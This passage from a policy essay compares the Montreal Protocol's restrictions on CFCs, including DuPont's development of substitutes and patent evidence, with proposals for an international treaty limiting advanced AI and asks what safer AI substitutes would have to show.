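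Dasdan argues that AI does have the structure that Sunstein found missing from ozone. Dasdan lists five conditions that together produce such a trap:

1. There are many independent players.
2. Each player's choice can harm the others.
3. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.
4. All of them would do better if everyone cooperated.
5. Agreements are hard to enforce.

By the EPA's figures, ozone did not meet the third condition for the United States, but Dasdan thinks AI meets all five. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, which supports Dasdan on the third condition. The United States would pay most of the cost of stopping and get only a short delay in return, with no equivalent of the $1,352 billion in the ozone case.

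The ozone figures should be read with some caution. Sunstein adapts a 1997 Canadian study that Barrett also uses, and finds global benefits of about $1.1 trillion against costs of $235 billion between 1987 and 2060. The net gain of about $900 billion is roughly a quarter of the EPA's figure for the United States alone, partly because the EPA counted harms for another century. Sunstein accepts that all these numbers are open to question and that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. The argument depends only on American officials having believed that the benefits were much larger than the costs.

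Others doubt that such totals explain what governments do. Daniel Magraw, in a reply published with the 2008 version of Sunstein's article, criticised cost-benefit analysis as unreliable. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post by someone who commented on Sunstein's work at a conference, objects that national policy does not always follow the national total. A small group that would lose a lot often has more influence than a large public whose members would each gain a little. This weakens the argument in both directions, since Washington might have rejected an ozone treaty that was good for the country and might one day accept an AI treaty whose costs fall mainly on a few companies.

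Sunstein's own history shows how quickly a government can change its view of its interests. In 1982, members of the American delegation said they would not have banned CFCs in spray cans if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. A year later the United States was asking other countries to adopt the same ban, which would have cost Americans almost nothing. In 1987 the White House budget office still opposed strict controls, while the EPA wanted them. A study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the dispute by finding that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the costs.

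The American calculation also doesn't explain why other countries agreed to limits. The European Community wanted only a freeze, but accepted a 50 per cent cut as a compromise with the United States, which had proposed 95 per cent. Developing countries did not expect to gain enough from cuts to make them without aid. Sunstein thinks many governments were willing to make large cuts only if others did too. The treaty got these countries to accept limits they would probably not have chosen alone. It could do so because the United States was already convinced, and no leading AI power is similarly convinced today.

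### Which uses of the treaty survive

The objections do much more damage to some uses of the ozone treaty than to others.

| Objection | Binding halt or phase-down | General treaty first | Scientific panel | Trade penalties and fund | Evidence that restraint is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is harder to define | Serious | Slight | Slight | Moderate | Slight |
| The market is larger | Moderate | Slight | Slight | Moderate | Moderate |
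| More firms are involved | Moderate | Slight | Slight | None | None |
| AI has strategic value | Serious | Moderate | Moderate | Serious | Serious |
| The leading state gains little by acting alone | Serious | Serious | None | Moderate | Moderate |

The difficulty of defining AI weakens some uses of the Montreal Protocol comparison more than others. A halt needs a quantity that inspectors can measure, and they cannot yet confirm how much training a set of chips has done. A general treaty can leave the measure to a later protocol, and a panel can study AI without defining it in law. The case for trade penalties is moderately weaker, because customs officers can recognise a chip, but Schwab's suggestion of conditions on market access would require governments to define an AI service. The Montreal Protocol is only slightly less impressive as evidence that restraint is possible if the product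 it restricted was easy to name.

**Market size.** A halt would cost the industry about seven times more in annual sales than the CFC cuts did, not 400 times more. A general treaty and a panel would cost companies very little. A fund might have to cover larger losses, but the larger market also makes exclusion from that market a stronger penalty. Because the sacrifice in 1987 was smaller, the Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence about a larger one.

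A halt could begin with a few companies and chip factories, but to last it would have to cover small clusters and firms that do not exist yet. More firms would also mean somewhat more lobbying over a general treaty and more company secrets obstructing a panel's work. The number of firms does not weaken the case for trade penalties, because a chip embargo would have fewer suppliers to control than the CFC ban did. It also does not weaken the Montreal Protocol as evidence that restraint is possible, since the most advanced AI comes from about as few companies as CFCs did.

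Governments that think AI will decide their security have a strong reason to refuse a halt, or to join one and cheat. They could still sign a treaty of general duties, but they would resist any later protocol that restricted their armed forces. They can also support a panel while keeping military AI out of its work, as the UN's members did. Trade penalties would be less effective still, because a state that expects a decisive advantage from AI will not give it up for chips or a grant. The ozone treaty provides no evidence that states will give up a source of military power, so arms control treaties are a better example for that purpose.

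**National self-interest.** A halt depends most on the leading state, which would gain little by going first. A general treaty is just as vulnerable to this objection, because its value depends on the limits that are supposed to follow. Sunstein notes that the United States was the first industrial country to ratify the 1992 climate convention, then refused the binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol. In the ozone case, trade penalties and payments changed many countries' calculations, but the United States had not needed them, and nobody knows whether they would work on a leading state. The Montreal Protocol is still some evidence that states can accept restraint, because the Europeans agreed to cuts they had opposed. The objection does not apply to a panel, which would burden the leading state very little and could produce the kind of study that helped change the American position in 1987.

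## Whether substitutes for CFCs came before the treaty or because of it

Critics who call ozone an easy problem often say that CFCs were easy to replace. If CFC makers already had replacements in 1987, governments only approved a change that industry was ready to make, and the treaty is a weak precedent for limiting a technology with no replacement. If the makers developed replacements because of the treaty, governments might be able to restrict AI before an alternative exists and expect companies to find one.

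Writers disagree about which came first. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* also puts technology first, arguing that progress on substitutes in the 1970s made political action easier. *Lessons from Ozone* puts the treaty first, saying that DuPont spent years calling alternatives impossible and then announced workable ones shortly after governments signed.

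Each account is partly right, because "substitute" can mean a molecule that chemists know about, one that has passed safety tests, one that factories can buy by the tonne, or one that a company can sell at a profit. Long before the treaty, CFC makers had substitutes only in the first sense.

### What DuPont had before 1987

The substitute molecules themselves were known long before the treaty. A good replacement had to behave much like a CFC but contain less chlorine, which left chemists few options. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. Chemists were patenting compounds of this kind in the 1930s, according to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), and manufacturers were already producing HCFC-22 on a large scale before the treaty.

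DuPont began looking for CFC substitutes in the mid-1970s. It picked out HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980, Dialogue Earth reports. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says the company spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s.

Work on CFC substitutes stopped around 1981. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes the candidates found by then as either too toxic or too costly. Manufacturers expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more because the new Reagan administration did not want to regulate. Richard Heckert, who later chaired DuPont, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

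Outside experts were not much more hopeful. In 1979 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25 per cent at any price, and a committee of the National Academy of Sciences put the limit at 50 per cent. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites both figures and explains that people who wanted larger cuts lacked the technical knowledge to rebut industry's claims. The United States ended nearly all its CFC production by 1996.

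In September 1986, a year before the treaty was signed, DuPont came out in favour of an international limit on CFC emissions. In the same statement, Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division, said the company had found compounds that would work in some uses of CFCs but not all, and that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to commercialise them. DuPont thought that, with the right incentives, it could introduce alternatives in volume in roughly five years, allowing time for toxicity tests, new plants and changes to customers' equipment.

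This statement supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that DuPont had candidates before the treaty but did not intend to bring them to market without regulation. DuPont had some interest in blaming the market for its decision to stop research, but its behaviour fits that explanation. Falkner reports that it revived the programme in 1986, when negotiators were already working on a protocol, so the prospect of a treaty was apparently enough to restart the research.

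European producers suspected that DuPont had changed its position because of a secret technical breakthrough. DuPont did have a head start on substitutes, but its statements over the next two years suggest that it did not yet have a finished product.

### What was still missing when governments signed

In March 1988, six months after the signing, DuPont's chairman refused a request to stop making CFCs. Three weeks later, according to NJIT's timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*, the company announced that it would stop as substitutes became available. Between the two decisions, the NASA-led review of the ozone hole reported losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well.

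Even then, DuPont did not have a replacement ready for refrigerators. Company officials told the Los Angeles Times that alternatives for the main uses were at least five years away (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*). HFC-134a still had to pass health and environmental tests. DuPont had recently begun a two-year test of a promising solvent for the electronics industry, but before the test ended, biologists warned the company against using the compound because it was highly toxic to laboratory animals. "There aren't any guarantees," said Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of the Freon division.

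DuPont announced that it would develop substitutes, so the claim that it announced workable ones soon after the treaty is too strong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that in August 1988 users still knew of no alternative as efficient and durable as the CFCs they were buying. After the treaty took effect in 1989, GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was reviewing the government's efforts to find out whether substitutes were safe.

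Work then went faster than expected. Thirteen producers worldwide, most of them rivals, had agreed to share the cost of testing the new chemicals for toxicity and environmental harm. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. According to Falkner, DuPont spent more than $30 million on research into alternatives in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. DuPont says it spent a total of $500 million developing substitutes in the years after the treaty, according to MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007). That is about seven times what it had spent in the late 1970s, without adjusting for inflation.

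### Why DuPont expected to make money

By the mid-1980s the most common CFCs earned DuPont little. The American ban on most CFC spray cans had left producers with too many plants, and they had to offer large customers big discounts. The substitutes were harder to make, so fewer companies could compete and prices would be higher. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont supported international limits largely for this reason.

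Higher prices for substitutes were tolerable because the coolant was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator or a car. In 1987, experts convened by the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. At the top of both ranges, an air conditioner that held one kilogram would cost $7 more to fill. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate five to ten times, which would add less than $16. Still, few manufacturers would pay the extra while their competitors could legally buy CFCs.

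The limits also raised profits on CFCs themselves. An analyst told The Christian Science Monitor that DuPont's profits from CFCs were 50 per cent higher in 1987 than in 1986, and the EPA projected that shortages caused by the treaty would bring the five American producers about $7 billion. Congress later taxed some of this away.

Maxwell and Briscoe point out that DuPont had worked out the commercial case two years before the 1988 decision. Company officials denied that money drove the decision. One testified, perhaps accurately, that nobody discussed the financial effect during the week they made it.

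The money at stake was also modest. The Los Angeles Times put the CFC market at $2.7 billion a year, about a quarter of Scher's rough figure. Using the newspaper's figure, adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's sales are about 28 times the size of the CFC market, rather than seven times.

### Patents before and after the treaty

Dugoua used patent records to test whether companies already had substitutes for CFCs before the treaty. If they did, the treaty should have had little effect on research, apart from a rush to patent any substitutes they had kept secret.

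The study followed 14 molecules that experts of the time considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. It counted the American patents that mentioned each one and compared the counts with those for other industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Before 1987 the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year. From 1988 to 1992 it appeared in about 21 more a year than the comparison predicted, an increase of almost 400 per cent. A second method, which treated the 14 molecules as one group and built a closer match from the other chemicals, gave an increase of about 135 per cent. Mentions in scientific articles rose by similar proportions.

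Patents on CFC substitutes increased gradually after the treaty was signed, and the increase became statistically significant in 1989. Patents on HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty to about 30 a year between 1987 and 1990. Most of the companies that patented substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, but those that had still filed 57 per cent of the patents.

Dugoua also found that within weeks of the signing, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for patents that later inventors cited heavily. This favours the view that substitutes came before the treaty, since the companies had evidently done some useful work already.

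The figures are good evidence that most of the research came after 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. The comparison chemicals show what would have happened without any action on ozone. They cannot separate the effect of the 1987 treaty from the effects of the stricter limits of 1990 and 1992, or of the discovery in March 1988 that chlorine was to blame for ozone loss. Dugoua checked whether consumers caused the rise in patents, and found that patents also rose for substitutes the public never encountered, such as those used in industrial chillers.

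### Replacements that the users found

Much of the argument about substitutes concerns what DuPont had in its laboratories, but many CFC users did not switch to another DuPont chemical.

Electronics companies used CFC-113 to wash circuit boards after soldering. In January 1988 the telephone company AT&T announced a water-based method that cleaned as well as CFC-113, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). Other companies stopped washing the boards. Washing had removed the corrosive residue left by ordinary flux, a substance that cleans the metal so the solder will stick. Engineers at Ford in São Paulo had made a less corrosive flux from local plants, which helped inspire a "no-clean" process.

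These companies did not wait for the new solvent DuPont had hoped to sell them, and the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business shrank. "The writing was on the wall," the environmental manager of one electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe. The firm preferred to change at its own pace before someone forced it to. AT&T's announcement came only four months after the signing, so some of the work probably began earlier. But the expectation of limits gave other firms a reason to adopt the results.

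Users of other chemicals also found that they could do without:

- The makers of American spray cans had switched to cheaper propellants, pumps and roll-ons in the 1970s, before the treaty.
- Garages bought equipment to recover and recycle the coolant from car air conditioners, which mechanics had been venting into the air.
- Fire protection specialists stopped releasing halons in tests and training, which had caused 90 per cent of halon emissions.

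Andersen and colleagues estimate that only about 15 per cent of the uses of ozone-depleting chemicals switched to HFCs and related compounds. In the other 85 per cent or so, users changed to a different technology, contained the chemicals better or gave up the product. Some of these writers organised the projects they describe, so they have reason to present them favourably, but Maxwell and Briscoe give much the same account of electronics.

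Carmakers influenced the chemical companies in turn. Before regulators had approved HFC-134a or anyone was producing it commercially, the carmakers jointly announced that they would adopt it as soon as they could get it. Chemical companies could then build plants knowing that they had buyers.

### A modest first limit and a harder second one

In early 1988, *Implications of the Montreal Protocol for atmospheric emissions of alternative chemicals* estimated that countries could initially meet the treaty's 50 per cent cut with alternative chemicals alone, and more easily with recycling and simple savings. A complete phase-out was much harder because it required new coolants for refrigerators and cars. The claim that substitutes already existed is therefore roughly right for the cut governments agreed in 1987, but wrong for the phase-out they agreed in 1990.

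Dugoua uses this difference to answer economists who have argued that governments sign treaties only when the required cuts are cheap enough that they would have made most of them anyway. Dugoua accepts that the first cut was cheap but argues that complying with it made the next one cheaper.

Suppose each half of a phase-out is worth 10 to a country. The first half costs 4 and the second costs 15, so the country agrees only to the first. If the research companies do to comply lowers the cost of the second half to 8, the country will agree to that as well. The first limit has to be binding, or companies will not do the research.

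Falkner adds that influence ran in both directions. Governments never seriously considered running their own research programmes, so they relied on companies to tell them what was feasible. The companies' choice of technology shaped later limits. Imperial Chemical Industries moved quickly into HFCs, while DuPont also expanded HCFC production. European governments came to favour earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States did. Dialogue Earth quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the issue a "chicken-and-egg situation" in which substitutes needed regulation and regulation needed at least the promise of substitutes.

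### The objection that AI has no substitute

Campaigners for an AI treaty can ask for limits now if limits can come before a substitute technology. Otherwise, they should first build a safer kind of AI and ask for limits once it works. The ozone history supports setting limits before a substitute is on sale, but governments in 1987 could point to particular molecules as possible substitutes, and the leading manufacturer had told them it needed about five years to bring substitutes to market.

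Those who want to limit AI offer less of a substitute than there was for CFCs. MAGIC offers narrow AI and future general-purpose systems with known limits, while MIRI and PauseAI mainly offer continued use of existing models.

| | HFC-134a in September 1987 | Narrow AI | General-purpose AI with known limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known design | Yes, for more than a decade | Yes | Early ideas only |
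| Proven safety | No, most tests were still to come | Depends on the system | No |
| Commercial supply | No, about five years away | Yes, for particular jobs | No |
| Profit | Only if the law restricted CFCs | Yes, for particular jobs | Unlikely while ordinary models are legal |

The best reply to the objection comes from the electronics companies. No single product replaced CFCs, and most users switched to something other than a similar chemical. Similarly, a hospital could use one system to read scans and a bank another to detect fraud, while both kept today's general models for other work. A halt to more capable models does not require one new system that does everything those models would have done.

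Substitutes work for many of the jobs people want AI to do now, but less well for what companies and governments hope to get from more capable AI. People used CFCs to get cold food and clean circuit boards, and were content to get them another way. The buyers of frontier AI often want general ability itself, because a system that can take on any task might replace whole teams of staff or speed up research in every field. Campaigners for a halt fear that same ability, so a substitute that removed the danger might also remove much of what buyers are paying for.

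A limit on AI could also push research in the wrong direction. Companies responded to restrictions on CFCs by using less of them or replacing them, both of which helped the ozone layer. Restrictions on training computation instead give developers a reason to get more ability out of each FLOP, which weakens the limit. A rule tied to what a model can do, like the deployment thresholds Schwab suggests, would give companies a better reason to work on safer designs, provided the tests were hard to cheat.

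It is also unclear which AI company would act as DuPont did. DuPont backed limits on CFCs when they were barely profitable and it expected to lead in substitutes. The leading AI companies expect their largest profits from more capable general models. A company that trailed in those but led in narrow or safer systems would have more to gain from a treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe advise environmental campaigners to look for firms in that position.

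### What would show that a safer substitute works

For CFCs, chemists could measure how much ozone a compound destroyed, and biologists could expose animals to the compound for two years. AI has no equally settled tests, but the proposals suggest what to look for.

Narrow AI would have to do the jobs that people now give to general models. Researchers could test narrow systems on a range of these jobs and compare the quality and the full cost, including the cost of running many systems instead of one. They would also need to check that users could not easily retrain or link the narrow systems to recover the abilities that the limits were meant to prevent.

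For a general-purpose system with known limits, the developers should state before training what it will be unable to do. Independent testers would then try to make it do those things, with full access and enough time. The developers would have to repeat this with larger versions, because a prediction that holds for a small model may fail for a big one. One clear failure would count for more than many successes, since the appeal of such a system is that its makers understand it.

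A safer AI system would also have to attract customers. In the ozone case, carmakers promised to buy HFC-134a before it was available. A similar promise from large buyers of AI, such as governments and banks, would be good evidence that the safer system was useful enough to replace ordinary ones, and would give developers a reason to finish it.

Even a system that passed all these tests might cause a different harm, as HFCs did. An AI system that could never escape human control might still be very good at fraud or surveillance, so testers would also have to look for dangers other than the one the substitute was meant to avoid.
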